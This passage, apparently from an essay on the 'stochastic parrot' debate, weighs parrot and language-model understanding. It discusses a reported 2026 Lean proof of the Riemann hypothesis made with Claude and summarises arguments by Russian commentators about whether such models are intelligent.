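Mawhorter (2026), a critic of what he calls the AI hype movement, argues in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?* that a person can have a real conversation with a parrot about food, because the parrot knows what "cracker" refers to and both sides form mental states similar enough for the conversation to work. A language model has the opposite strengths. It can follow a page of argument, which a parrot can't, but it has never encountered a cracker. The parrot therefore has a good claim to "understanding" if that means connecting words with things, while the model has a better one if it means knowing what follows from what.

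### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computer checks described in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed the result.

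An ordinary parrot repeats what it has heard, and nobody had a proof for Claude to repeat. Haphazardly stitching text together is not a plausible explanation either. If each line had a 99.9999% chance of being right, and the mistakes were independent, all 17 million lines would be right about once in 24 million attempts. This calculation is a little unfair to the sceptic, because a model working with Lean can detect a failed step and try another. But Lean only checks whether a step is valid, and most valid steps do not lead towards the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing the ones that do is the difficult part of mathematics.

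Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof isn't evidence of what Claude would have done alone. It is still very hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't produce anything new.

Claude's Lean proof doesn't refute the view that language models don't understand what they produce. A Lean proof is an unusually bad test of that view, because its correctness can be checked from its form alone. The program that checks it applies rules to symbols and needs no understanding of prime numbers. A defender of Bender's argument can say that Claude did something similar on a vastly larger scale, and that mathematicians supplied the meaning when they read the result as a statement about primes.

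This reply preserves the argument about meaning but makes the parrot label much less damaging. If a system can help solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years without understanding it, then solving problems doesn't require understanding in that sense. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems can accept the reply and still call the system intelligent. It would also be a very unfamiliar kind of intelligence, since a human mathematician who did the same work would know what a prime number was.

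### The Russian argument

Russian writers disagree along similar lines. Denis Tulinov, who writes the Telegram channel "Vagus nerve", argues in *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot*, a column for the Russian outlet T-invariant, that it makes no sense to stop training ChatGPT and other models. The parrot argument doesn't settle whether training should stop, because a system that understands nothing can still do harm, such as emptying a bank account, and one that understands a great deal may be harmless.

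Kudryavtsev's view that a language model is only an elaborate autocomplete bears more directly on Karelov's claim. It is unclear whether Karelov has debated him, Tulinov or any other named critic. An autocomplete works differently from a person, so Kudryavtsev could agree that the models are non-human and deny only that they are intelligent. To defend that denial now, he would have to name something that intelligence requires and that a system can lack while proving new theorems. He might name consciousness or a connection between words and things, but each would need its own argument, because the fact that a system completes text doesn't show that it lacks either one or that intelligence requires them.
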